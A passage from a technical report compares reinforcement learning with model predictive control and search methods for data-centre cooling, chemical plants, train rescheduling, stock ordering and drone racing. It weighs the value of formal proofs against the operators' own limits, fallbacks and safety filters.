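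average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45 °F (about 7 °C). A combination with an average prediction of 44.6 °F and a spread of 0.3 passes because the two add up to 44.9, but one with the same average and a spread of 0.6, where the networks disagree more, fails at 45.2. The controller normally picks the passing combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of cases, it tries a promising combination with a less certain prediction so that it keeps learning.

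Luo and colleagues compared this controller with Trane's rule-based one for three months at each site. The two controllers ran on alternate days so that weather and demand patterns would be similar for both. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the commercial building.

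This design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison. The baseline was also fairly demanding, because engineers had tuned Trane's rules while preparing the sites. However, the tests took place between the hot and cool seasons, and the controller saved most in cool weather with light loads. On hot days the equipment runs near full capacity and there is little left to optimise, so the saving over a full year could be smaller.

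Some of the saving came from varying the temperature of the water from the cooling towers, which Trane's controller kept fixed. The learned controller often made the water colder, which used more power in the towers but saved more in the chillers.

Luo and colleagues preferred RL partly because MPC would need a detailed physical model of each building. Lazic and colleagues had used MPC without such a model, but on a server floor, where the equipment is simpler. No MPC controller was tested at either of Luo and colleagues' sites, so the 9% and 13% savings combine the benefits of optimisation and learning. A chiller should not switch on and off more than once in two hours, but the networks had a horizon of only 15 minutes, so engineers wrote rules for how many chillers to run instead of leaving that to the networks. This is a small version of the unit commitment problem and could probably be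 solved with a MIP too.

### Learning from old records

Meta has used reinforcement learning in its own data centres since 2021. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that trained in a physics-based simulator and then set the airflow in one data-centre region. It replaced simple logic that used a few inputs, and it cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4% while temperatures stayed within their limits. By 2024, Meta was extending the controller to its other existing data centres.

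Offline RL learns only from past records, without a simulator or live experiments. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied it to two rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing website. They had 15 to 20 months of records, but the old PID controllers had used only a narrow range of settings, the same problem that Lazic and colleagues met. They compensated by building physical knowledge into the model, including which sensors and cooling units were near each other and a requirement that its predictions be consistent when time runs backwards.

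Over 2,000 hours, Zhan and colleagues observed no breaches of the temperature limit. Compared with PID control, the learned controller cut the air-cooling units' energy use, relative to the servers', by 14% to 21%. The 20% and 21% results compare runs of one or two days in autumn with a baseline of a few hours in May. In a fairer test, the learned controller ran on four units for 14 days, followed by PID control for another 14, and the learned controller was more efficient at every server load. Some authors were from Global Data Solutions, a company that part-funded the work and supported the experiments.

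The savings were small in absolute terms. Under PID control, the second room's cooling units used about 6% as much energy as its servers, compared with 4.85% under the learned controller. With a server load of 620 kW, the difference is about 7.4 kW, which saves $6,500 a year at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would pay for less than seven days of an engineer's time at the rate used for the Indiana house, so, as with houses, a proof would have to cover many similar rooms to pay for itself.

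Zhan and colleagues also compared several methods, including the MPC method of Lazic and colleagues, on a small test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Their own controller was the most efficient of those that kept the air cool enough. Two other learned controllers saved energy but repeatedly let the air get too warm, so a cheap test rig can reveal serious failures in learned controllers. But each run lasted only six hours, and with one cooling unit the rig could not test coordination between units, which gave MPC much of its advantage on Google's server floor.

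### MPC in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants adopted MPC much earlier. According to webcast slides from AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, the method took hold at Shell and other refineries in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when microprocessors made it cheaper. There are tens of thousands of installations, according to the slides, mostly in oil and petrochemicals. Engineers usually build the model from tests on the plant rather than deriving it from chemistry.

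These plants suit MPC because they have many interacting variables and because the most profitable operating point usually lies at a limit. Suppose a product may contain at most 1% impurity, and removing impurity takes steam. If the impurity level varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, an operator who wants to stay two standard deviations below the limit has to aim for 0.8%. An MPC controller that halves the variation can aim for 0.9% without exceeding the limit more often. The plant then saves the steam needed to remove the extra 0.1 percentage points. The saving comes from a smaller safety margin, which engineers can justify with a record of measurements.

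Industry had over 2,000 MPC installations by the mid-1990s, and Qin and Badgwell have surveyed both linear and nonlinear MPC. An industry estimate made when there were 5,000 to 10,000 installations put their total benefit at $1–2 billion a year, or very roughly $200,000 per installation. In a plant that already uses MPC, this benefit is the baseline for a learned controller.

### Yokogawa's controllers at ENEOS and Aramco

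The usual methods cannot control some processes. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that the chemical company ENEOS Materials had formally adopted Yokogawa's RL controller for one of them, a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The controller adjusts two valves to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible.

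The companies say that neither PID control nor "advanced process control", a term that usually covers MPC, could do this, so experienced staff had been working the valves by hand. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* lists changes in the weather as one reason. Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator of the plant. Operators then entered its recommended valve settings themselves before it controlled the valves directly. It ran for 35 days in early 2022 and, after a maintenance shutdown, for most of the following year.

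Yokogawa and ENEOS report that steam use fell 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this counts only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the percentage saving for the whole plant was smaller. The figures are the companies' own, and Yokogawa sponsored the trade magazine account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, so neither source is independent.

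If conventional control could not run the column, manual operation was the best alternative, and the whole saving counts as value added by the learned controller. The companies' account only partly supports this. It shows that the plant's existing control systems had failed, but these may have used a simple model. Engineers could have put Yokogawa's simulator inside a nonlinear MPC controller, but the companies do not report trying that.

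Yokogawa (2025) later announced a larger project with the oil company Aramco at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated RL controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with amine, a chemical that absorbs them. Yokogawa reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity, with a detailed evaluation still under way. As at ENEOS, the savings are the companies' own claims, and Yokogawa doesn't say what the baseline was or whether MPC had run the unit before.

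### What the operators used in place of a proof

In each case, the operator limited the harm that the learned controller could do:

| Controller | Limits on its actions | Fallback | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | Operators' limits, with separate checks in the cloud and on site | On-site rules, after a breach or whenever an operator chooses | Continuous monitoring, and rejection of low-confidence actions |
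| Luo and colleagues' two sites | 59 limits on settings and 24 on predicted readings | Trane's rules, after a serious breach, a software failure or a manual switch | Safety checks in the building management system |
| Zhan and colleagues' server rooms | Penalties for warm air during training, and averaging to prevent abrupt changes | PID control, which kept running the other units at first | Handover of four units, then six, then all |
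| ENEOS distillation column | A band of 5% either side of the target liquid level | The plant's normal control system | Safety instrumentation, and operators who can stop the AI |
| Fadhili gas plant | None described | None described | Simulator tests, and the existing plant's safety functions |

The value of a proof about the neural networks would have depended on the limit. It would have added nothing for the 59 limits on settings, which Luo and colleagues could already guarantee because ordinary software checked each setting before sending it.

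The other 24 limits apply to readings such as water temperature, which depend on the weather, demand and how the equipment responds. Luo and colleagues considered these limits impossible to guarantee. In principle, a proof could have shown that the supply water stays below 45 °F for every load and outdoor temperature in a stated range. But the site managers allowed small breaches, and Trane's own controller broke the limits about as often as the learned one. Requiring a proof would therefore have held the learned controller to a stricter standard than Trane's.

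Writing down the limits took a lot of work even without a proof, because the managers had never had to state them so precisely. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and others ruled out things that Trane's controller did routinely. A proof would have started from the same list of limits, including its mistakes.

A proof would also have relied on the same sensors as the controller. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe. The learned controller allowed for this by setting the chiller to 47 °F, so that the pipe's sensor would read 45 °F. If the pipe's sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm, and a proof that assumed accurate sensors would not have prevented it.

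For the Chinese server rooms, a proof could have covered conditions that the tests missed. If breaches happen independently and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 13 a year. The value of ruling those out depends on how much harm a breach does. Zhan and colleagues kept the air supply to the servers below 25 °C, whereas Meta's data centres allow up to 30 °C, so a brief breach would probably do no damage.

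At Google, a proof might have allowed a wider operating range. If a site spent $2 million a year on cooling energy and the range Google chose missed savings of 3%, a proof could recover at most $60,000 a year, and less if experience would have persuaded the operators to widen the range anyway.

The ENEOS operators might have valued a proof mainly at the beginning. During the 35-day test, several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They became comfortable with it by watching it work. A proof about the controller itself would also have had to be redone for each new version. The plant installed one after the 2022 shutdown, and staff were later developing another.

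### Whether these jobs were too easy to count

Supporters of verified AI can reply that these are supervisory tasks. The learned controller only suggests targets, and other systems prevent a disaster whatever it suggests. On this view, the cases provide no evidence about equipment that lacks such protection.

The description fits Google's system and the two commercial sites, where lower-level controllers carried out the set-points, better than it fits the others. Zhan and colleagues' controller sent fan speeds and valve openings straight to the cooling units, and Yokogawa's moved the valves on a working distillation column. The operators did not ask for a proof even for these direct control tasks. The Japanese government even helped pay for the ENEOS test through a scheme to promote industrial safety, according to Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical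 plant*.

However, the point about other protection is right, as it was for the learned software on power grids. These operators had already paid for safety systems that did not depend on the neural network, so a guarantee about the network would have covered much of the same risk. The same will be true of many other factories and buildings, which limits how much verified AI can add there.

Such protection works only if it acts in time and can put the system into a safe state. A distillation column can return to manual control or shut down. A server room allows less time to respond. With 600 kW of servers, 3,000 cubic metres of air and no cooling, the air would warm by about 10 °C a minute, before allowing for the heat that the equipment absorbs. Zhan and colleagues' controller acted only every five minutes, so limiting it to four of the eleven units in one room gave real protection, because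 the other seven would have kept running if it had failed. When it controlled all the units, more depended on the fallback. A power grid is harder still to protect, because it cannot be switched off safely while engineers investigate.

The published cases are also mostly successes, and operators who rejected a learned controller had little reason to write about it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that pure black-box controllers are difficult to deploy in critical infrastructure. Zhan and colleagues did not try the rival methods in the working data centre, partly because those methods might lack strong safety assurance. Safety concerns have therefore kept some learned controllers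 out of use, even though Zhan and colleagues deployed theirs without a formal proof.

To overcome that concern, developers mostly propose more testing. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, describes a typical sequence. The controller trains in a simulator with hand-written limits, then runs a small physical rig. Next it works in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where engineers log its decisions without carrying them out, and finally takes supervised control of a non-critical part. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) likewise proposes digital twins, simulations of a particular installation, to make deployment more reliable.

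Another obstacle, according to Luo and colleagues, is the amount of engineering, modelling and problem definition that each new site needs, even without a proof.

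## Train rescheduling and warehouse stock: search methods against learned policies

In a chemical plant, engineers limit what a learned controller can do while it runs. Software that schedules trains or orders stock can instead produce a plan for somebody to inspect before anyone acts on it. Dalrymple's candidate domains included supply chains, and rerouting trains after a breakdown is a similar scheduling problem. Researchers have tried both conventional and learned methods in both areas.

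### The Flatland competitions

When a train breaks down, dispatchers have minutes to decide which other trains should wait and which should take another route. Swiss Federal Railways runs more than 10,000 trains a day and helped to develop Flatland, a simplified simulator, to look for better methods. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes the second in a series of public competitions using the simulator, which the German and French railways also sponsored.

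A Flatland map is a grid in which each cell of track can hold one train. At every time step a train moves to the next cell or stops, and at a switch it may have a choice of direction. Trains break down at random for 20 to 50 steps. They cannot reverse, so two trains that meet on a single track are in a deadlock: they stay there for the rest of the run and block the trains behind them.

Leaving out a tiny bonus for getting every train home, the score for one map is:

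score = 1 − average arrival time / time limit

A train that never arrives counts as arriving at the time limit. With a limit of 500 steps, if nine trains arrive at step 100 and a tenth gets stuck, the average arrival time is 140 steps and the score is 0.72. Teams had eight hours to work through a series of ever larger maps, and their scores added up, so fast computation mattered as well as good routes. *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning with Soft Deadlines* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers expected this format to be difficult for methods that did not use RL.

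### The winning search method

A search method won anyway, and *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. The software puts the trains in order, usually with the shortest journeys first. It finds the quickest route for the first train and reserves the cells and times that train will occupy. For each later train, it finds the quickest route that avoids every cell already reserved at that time. The resulting plan has no collisions, but trains near the bottom of the list may have long waits.

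To improve the plan, the software picks a few trains, such as one with a long delay and the trains that hold it up. It deletes their routes, replans them in a random order, and keeps the new routes if total travel time falls. In tests for the first round of the competition, this shortened total travel time on 312 of 400 maps.

Breakdowns can turn a good plan into a deadlock. Suppose an eastbound train is due to cross a single-track section before a westbound one but breaks down just before entering it. If the westbound train enters on schedule, it will meet the broken train head-on at the far end. The software therefore makes trains pass each point in the planned order, however late they are, so the westbound train waits. Some of these waits are unnecessary, so the software also replans the trains that were due to cross the broken train's route after it.

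On the largest maps, planning became slow. With 3,256 trains, finding a route took about ten microseconds for the first trains and more than 34 seconds for some of the last, which had to avoid all the others. The team therefore stopped planning after a time limit, let the trains with routes set off, and planned the rest along the way. This also kept the network less crowded.

| 2020 competition | Best search entry | Best RL entry |
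|---|---|---|
| Score | 297.5 | 214.2 |
| Trains that arrived | 98.6% | 78.5% |
| Maps attempted | 363 | 336 |

The search method passed the RL entry's final score after 15 minutes. Most of its lead came from its simplest parts, planning the trains one by one and keeping them in order, which together scored 282.6. All the other improvements combined added 15 points.

In the best RL entry, each train used a neural network that took as input the track ahead, represented as a tree of possible routes up to three branches deep, and exchanged messages with nearby trains. Training rewarded a train for getting closer to its destination and for arriving, and penalised deadlocks. A train could set off only if a separate model predicted a high enough chance of arrival, initially 92%. The developers trained the networks on fairly small maps and warn that performance may fall on larger ones.

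Li and colleagues attribute the gap to deadlocks. Whether a train can safely enter a section may depend on the routes of many other trains, some of them far away. A search method has those routes and can calculate the answer, whereas a neural network has to predict it. This explanation is plausible, but the competition did not test it directly, which could have been done by giving a neural network every train's planned route.

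Flatland also suits search unusually well because the planner has the exact rules of the simulated railway, and only the breakdowns are uncertain. A model of a real railway has more errors, but the methods seem to transfer. According to *Flatland-RL* (2020), Swiss Federal Railways adapted some of the best methods from the 2019 competition to its own scheduling data.

### What changed by 2026

The next competition, Flatland 3, added timetables and trains of different speeds. An updated version of the same search method won with 141.0 points, while the best RL entry scored 27.9. In *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) then trained a network whose input covered track much further ahead. It scored 125.3, which would have placed third.

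The two methods' scores are closer than their arrival rates because trains that arrive late or not at all still earn partial credit. Only 66.4% of trains arrived under the new RL method, compared with 88.0% under the winning search. On the largest maps, the RL method still scored 0.72 when only 39% of trains arrived. It also seems to have taken much longer. If Jiang and colleagues' average times are per map, it took about 21 hours to run all 150 maps, while competitors had two hours.

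A more recent RL method appears to beat search. Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, trained one network to decide when a train should set off and another to steer it. With 80 trains on a small map, about half arrived and no more than 5% were in deadlock. This was better than their own rerun of the method that won in 2020.

But the rerun did much worse than the published results. Castagna and colleagues attribute this to running every train at full speed, whereas they say the original tests used a mixture of speeds. That cannot explain the 2020 method's worse results, because all trains in that competition ran at the same speed, as Chen and colleagues confirm. In the competition's first round, Li and colleagues got every train to its destination on maps with up to 400 trains. Castagna and colleagues also mention deadlocks in the rerun, which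 the rule about keeping trains in order should have prevented. The rerun may have left out part of the method, or its time limits may have been shorter. Until somebody settles this, the result is weak evidence that RL has overtaken search.

Learning may be more useful as part of a search method or as a copy of one. Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart (2026), in *Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling*, first trained a network to imitate a search solver and then improved it with RL. The network did up to 23% better than another learned method. This approach is attractive because each train could act on local information, whereas the solver needs a view of the whole railway. TU Dresden's *Sebastian Sehmisch wins TRA Young Researchers Award 2026* (2026) describes a hybrid that uses machine learning to shrink the problem before an optimiser solves it, much as GE Vernova's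 researchers did for power stations.

Conventional methods also did well in DISPLIB, a train-dispatching competition that ended in 2025. A specially written tree search won first prize, and a method based on mixed-integer programming won third.

Germany's rail infrastructure company, DB InfraGO, uses a similar mixture in practice. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* describes software that combines optimisation, rules of thumb and machine learning to give dispatchers new recommendations every minute in four busy regions. Slides by Richta (2025), of DB InfraGO, describe mathematical optimisation as the software's core. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German railways' digitalisation programme, has also tested an RL planner, but in a simulation of the network around Magdeburg.

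### Ordering stock

A shop has to order goods before it knows how many customers will want them. If unsold goods are worth little the next day, as with newspapers, this is the newsvendor problem. Let u be the profit lost on each unit the shop is short, and let o be the loss on each unit left over. Another unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it, times u, exceeds the chance of not selling it, times o. The best order is therefore the smallest quantity q for which:

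probability that demand is at most q ≥ u / (u + o)

A hypothetical shop loses £4 on each unit it is short and £1 on each unit left over, so the ratio is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Daily demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 8 to 13. Demand is at most 11 with probability 0.67 and at most 12 with probability 0.83, so the shop should order 12, the smallest quantity whose probability reaches the ratio. Its expected profit is £39.67 a day, compared with £39.00 if it ordered 11, which is average demand rounded up.

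Suppose the shop has a forecast each morning of whether demand will fall in the lower or upper half of its range. Under the same rule, the shop orders 10 on low days and 13 on high days, and expected profit rises to £41.00. A perfect forecast would raise it to £42.00. In this example the optimal rule is worth 67p a day, and the low-or-high forecast is worth another £1.33.

If goods keep and customers are willing to wait, the shop can use a base-stock rule. It chooses a level S and orders enough at each review to return to it:

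order = S − stock in hand − stock on its way + units owed to customers

Suppose the figures above are for weekly demand, and the shop pays £1 a week for each unit it stores and £4 for each customer kept waiting. If deliveries take a week, today's order has to last until next week's order arrives, so S must cover two weeks of demand. The ratio is again 0.8. Two weeks' demand is at most 22 with probability 0.72 and at most 23 with probability 0.83, so S is 23. Average demand over two weeks is 21, and the other two units are a safety margin. With 7 units in hand and 3 on the way, the shop orders 13.

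### Learned ordering policies

The base-stock rule is optimal only under certain assumptions. Other policies can beat it if customers leave instead of waiting, or if the shop can choose between a cheap, slow supplier and a fast, expensive one. Gijsbrechts and colleagues (2022) tested deep RL on these two problems and on a third, in which warehouses supply other warehouses or shops. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, RL could match strong heuristics on some of the problems, but only after resource-intensive tuning, and specialised rules often beat it. *Solving Dual Sourcing Problems with Supply Mode Dependent Failure Rates* (2024) describes it as unclear which approach is better with two suppliers.

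These are textbook problems, with stated rules for demand and delivery. A real retailer has to estimate demand from past sales, which depend on the season, the price and other factors, and its suppliers may deliver late. Madeka and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained an ordering policy for Amazon under such conditions and reported a saving over the baseline in a field test.

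A retailer can train such a policy on its own records, because its orders have little effect on what customers want. Software can replay a past year with different orders and work out what each would have earned. In a week when the invented shop sold out, one more unit would have earned £4, and in a week with leftovers it would have lost £1. The software adjusts the network's orders a little in whichever direction would have raised total earnings, and repeats this over many products and weeks. Sales records understate demand whenever a product sold out, though, because they usually don't include the customers who left with nothing.

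The fairest baseline for such a policy would be a base-stock rule that uses an equally good forecast. The comparison also has to convert any reduction in stock into money. If a company holds £100 million of stock and spends 20% of that value a year on storage and finance, holding 10% less with no loss of sales saves £2 million a year.

Later systems combine the two approaches. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), also from Amazon, built known properties of optimal ordering rules into the network. The Chinese retailer Alibaba has deployed *DeepStock* (2026) on its Tmall shopping site. According to the *Survey*, ordinary deep RL was very sensitive to its settings and could produce orders that were hard to interpret, so DeepStock steers the network towards orders of the base-stock form.

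For both trains and stock, the evidence favours search when the model is accurate and fast to simulate, because search can try thousands of alternatives for the exact situation. Learning helps more when demand, delays and prices are hard to model by hand but the company has long records of them. In the shop, most of the extra profit came from the forecast, and a simple formula was enough to turn that forecast into an order.

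### Checking the plan instead of the planner

Checking a finished train plan is much easier than proving something about a neural network, because the proof has to cover every situation the network might meet. A plan checker goes through each time step and confirms that every train makes a move the track allows, that no two trains occupy the same cell, and that no two swap places. The largest map that Li and colleagues solved had 3,256 trains and a time limit of about 3,700 steps, so there are at most about 12 million train positions to check, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. DISPLIB's organisers published a checker for their competition, and it works equally well on plans from a search, a neural network or a heuristic written by AI.

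Many learned policies choose only the next move, but an operator can get a plan from one by running it in a simulator until every train arrives. The trains can follow this plan if it passes the check; otherwise, the operator uses a plan from the search method.

The check assumes that nothing breaks down, but keeping the trains in their planned order extends the guarantee to breakdowns. The earliest move in the plan that has not yet happened depends only on moves that were due before it. Those have already taken place, so the train can go as soon as it is in working order. Some train can therefore always move, and all of them eventually arrive. This holds for any valid plan, so nobody needs to verify the network that produced it.

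A guarantee that trains will eventually arrive can still allow long delays. Li and colleagues describe a loop of 50 trains that can advance only if all of them move at once. With frequent breakdowns, the chance that all 50 are working at a given step is about 0.14%. Passengers would want a guarantee about arrival times, which would require a reliable limit on how many trains break down and for how long.

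How much performance a method loses by being conservative also depends on how it prevents deadlocks. Li and colleagues tested an alternative that reserves each piece of track for one direction of travel until the trains with reservations have passed. It also rules out deadlocks, but on maps with 1,006 trains only 66% of trains arrived in time, compared with 96% under their own method.

On a real railway, a bad plan should cause delay rather than a crash. Li and colleagues note that signalling rules commonly forbid a train to enter a section of track until that section is clear, so signalling acts as a safety filter. At DB InfraGO, a dispatcher also makes the final decision and safety check.

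Germany's Federal Network Agency is legally responsible for checking whether the software treats competing train companies fairly. A proof could show that swapping two companies' names never changes a recommendation, but developers can achieve the same by not giving the software the names. Showing that a rule such as "fast trains go first" does not favour one company in practice is harder, and depends more on what the regulator considers fair than on verification.

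### What a guarantee about stock would cost

Ordinary software can enforce some limits on an order, as it did for cooling set-points. If a learned policy orders 10,000 units instead of 10, one line of code can reduce the order to what the warehouse or the budget allows.

Guaranteeing that the shop never runs out is expensive because it requires more stock. In the base-stock example, two weeks' demand can reach 26, so the shop would have to raise S from 23 to 26. Its expected weekly cost for storage and waiting customers would rise from £3.39 to £5.00. The shop could get this guarantee without AI by changing that one number in the rule. With a verified network, it would need just as much stock on hand or on order unless the network had information that ruled out the highest demand.

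For most goods, a proof of the learned policy would not be worth the money to the shop. A stock-out costs £4 per customer per week, and the rule already weighs this against the cost of storage. Testing a learned policy on a sample of products limits the loss if the policy is bad, and the shop can soon tell from its sales figures. Each retraining would also require a new proof, and *Solving Dual Sourcing Problems with Supply Mode Dependent Failure Rates* criticises one learned method because it needs frequent retraining for individual products, which is impractical for a company with thousands of spare parts.

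A shortage of medicine can harm patients, so a hospital may reasonably pay for much more certainty than a shop. But most of the protection comes from extra stock and a second supplier. A proof that the ordering software never lets stock run out would depend on assumptions about deliveries, and it would not hold if the only factory making the drug closed.

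## Racing drones and cars: what learning adds and what a safety filter costs

A dispatcher can check a train plan before any train moves, but a racing drone needs a new command about every hundredth of a second. It also flies so close to its physical limits that a small error can make it hit a gate. In 2023, researchers used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a neural network that clearly beat the best model-based controllers at this task. Other researchers have used miniature race cars to test a safety filter, which protects against a learned controller's mistakes without needing a proof about the controller's neural network.

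### The drone-racing comparison

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three controllers on an indoor course with seven gates. The first, trajectory tracking, spends hours computing the fastest possible flight in advance. MPC then tries to keep the drone at the planned position at every moment. The second, contouring control, is a form of MPC that follows a planned path but chooses its own speed. The third is a neural network that learned in a simulator, with no planned path. At each step of training it earned

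reward = distance to the next gate before the step − distance after it − 0.01 × rate of turn

A drone that gets 0.2 metres closer to the gate while turning at 5 radians per second receives a reward of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. A crash subtracts 10 from the reward, and finishing the race adds 10.

All three controllers relied on the same simple model of the drone, either for planning or for training. Song and colleagues tested them on that model with random changes to thrust and drag, then on a more realistic simulator, and finally on a real drone. In simulation, each controller started from 50 random positions. The table gives average lap times and success rates:

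| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

On the simple simulator, the conventional controllers were faster than RL when they finished, but they often crashed. They did much worse when the drone behaved differently from their model. Engineers had previously made them reliable by slowing them down. Trajectory tracking with reduced thrust took 6.12 seconds a lap, and contouring control tuned by an expert took 5.8 seconds. RL was about 8% faster than the contouring controller, though it still failed 15% of the time.

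### Why RL won

RL might have won because it is a better optimiser or because it had a better objective. To separate these explanations, Song and colleagues first trained an RL controller to track the same planned trajectory as MPC, with the same penalty for deviating from it. RL tracked the trajectory less accurately than MPC, and both did badly on the realistic simulator. They then trained two controllers with the same RL algorithm but different objectives. The one trained to track the trajectory failed on the realistic simulator, while the one trained to make progress towards the gates flew through all of them.

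They conclude that RL won because it optimised the task itself instead of a planned path. The fastest possible trajectory uses all the available thrust all the time, so a drone that falls behind has no spare thrust to catch up. A tracking controller still tries to return to the planned position, even if that means cutting a corner and hitting a gate. A controller rewarded for progress doesn't have to reach set positions at set times, so it has no need to catch up.

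If the objective explains the gap, a conventional controller with a better objective should be able to close it. *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024) did so on the same course. Ordinary contouring control penalises distance from the planned path, especially near gates. MPCC++ lets the drone fly anywhere inside an imaginary tunnel that narrows at each gate. On the real drone, ordinary contouring control with automatic tuning averaged 5.67 seconds and succeeded 59% of the time. Adding the tunnel reduced the average to 5.41 seconds with no failures, and adding a model correction fitted to flight data reduced it to 5.38 seconds.

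RL's lead had shrunk from 8% to 0.6% within a year, and most of the improvement came from the tunnel, which involves no learning. The new controller flew ten times without a failure, but at 95% confidence its crash rate could still be as high as one flight in four. Krinner and colleagues proved that a version with hard limits would never leave the tunnel if its model were right. They flew a version with soft limits because the solver could not reliably find an answer in real time with hard ones. They acknowledge that their approach took considerably more engineering than RL.

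*Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (Zhao, Guan and Li, 2025) puts RL's objective directly into MPC. The controller simulates thousands of random variations on its last plan and averages them, giving most weight to those that make the best progress towards the gates. In simulation, it was 2% faster than ordinary contouring control on one course, 7% faster on another and about equal on a third. On a small real course it was slower, taking 6.56 seconds against 5.84 for contouring control. The drone's onboard computer could simulate only a quarter as many variations as the desktop machine, which probably hurt performance.

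Results for cars are similar when the objectives match. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, raced a model car on a 17-metre track under RL and MPC, with the same vehicle model and nearly the same objective. Over 20 laps, RL averaged 5.768 seconds per lap and MPC 5.804. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty from lap-to-lap variation, and RL strayed outside the track 2.6 times as much as MPC, by a measure that combines distance and time. An RL controller trained without a model of the delays in the steering and motor averaged 6.785 seconds, a slowdown nearly 30 times as large as RL's lead over MPC.

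*Race to Recovery* (2026) still describes RL as the strongest demonstrated approach to driving and flying at the vehicle's limits. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) says that contouring control, including the tunnel version, achieves lap times comparable to RL's and is more consistent in real flights. For drones, the figures from Krinner and colleagues support the second view.

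### Whether the advantage carries over to infrastructure

RL's advantage should carry over where operators now optimise a stand-in for what they want, but mostly they already optimise the real objective. A unit commitment program minimises the cost of the schedule, and a heating controller minimises energy use and discomfort. Grid operators plan a day ahead, but dispatch minimises cost again every five minutes instead of trying to follow the earlier plan.

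The other conditions that favoured RL also apply less to infrastructure. A grid holds reserve that can correct an error, but the drone had no spare thrust. MISO gives its solver 20 minutes, compared with the milliseconds a drone controller has to decide. The survey by Reiter and colleagues lists direct comparisons of RL and MPC for power systems, chemical processes, greenhouses and road traffic. In the heating tests described above, RL had no clear lead over MPC.

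Some plants do use a stand-in for their real objective, such as Trane's fixed water temperature or the targets that Google's MPC at first shared with the PID controllers. At Google, a conventional controller improved when it dropped the stand-in, as one did with the tunnel for drones. RL probably has most to offer where engineers can simulate a plant but cannot write its real objective in a form that a solver can handle quickly. The distillation column at ENEOS may be one such plant.

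### How a predictive safety filter works

A 15% failure rate may be acceptable for a small drone in an empty hall, but not for a car on a road. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposed a predictive safety filter, which puts a small MPC problem between the learned controller and the machine.

At each step, the learned controller proposes an action, u_d. The filter then looks for a backup plan that starts with an action as close as possible to u_d and ends in a state known to be safe:

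minimise ‖u_d − u₀‖²

subject to x₀ = s, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), xᵢ ∈ X and uᵢ ∈ U for i = 0, …, N − 1, and x_N ∈ S

Here, s is the measured state, f is the model, X is the set of permitted states and U is the set of actions the machine can carry out. S is a set of states from which a simple, known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For a car, S might contain states close to the centre line at moderate speed.

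If a backup plan can start with u_d, the solution is u₀ = u_d and the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the action closest to u_d that still leaves a way to reach S. The machine takes one step, the learned controller proposes another action, and the filter solves the problem again. The problem does not reward speed or low cost, because the learned controller handles performance.

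If the model is exact and the filter finds a plan once, a plan will exist at every later step. The filter can always reuse the rest of its previous plan and add one step under the simple controller, which keeps the machine inside S. This argument does not depend on how the neural network works.

Suppose a cart is moving at 7 m/s towards a wall 15.5 metres away, and it can brake at 4 m/s². The learned controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s² for the next second. The cart would travel 8.5 metres and reach 10 m/s. It would then need 12.5 metres to stop but have only 7, so it would hit the wall. The safety filter reduces the acceleration to 1 m/s². The cart then travels 7.5 metres, reaches 8 m/s and can stop in the remaining 8 metres.

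If the ground is wet and the cart can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 10.7 metres to stop and hits the wall despite the filter. A filter designed for wet ground would have allowed an acceleration of only about 0.1 m/s², which is more conservative than safety requires on a dry day.

### Miniature race cars and the cost in speed

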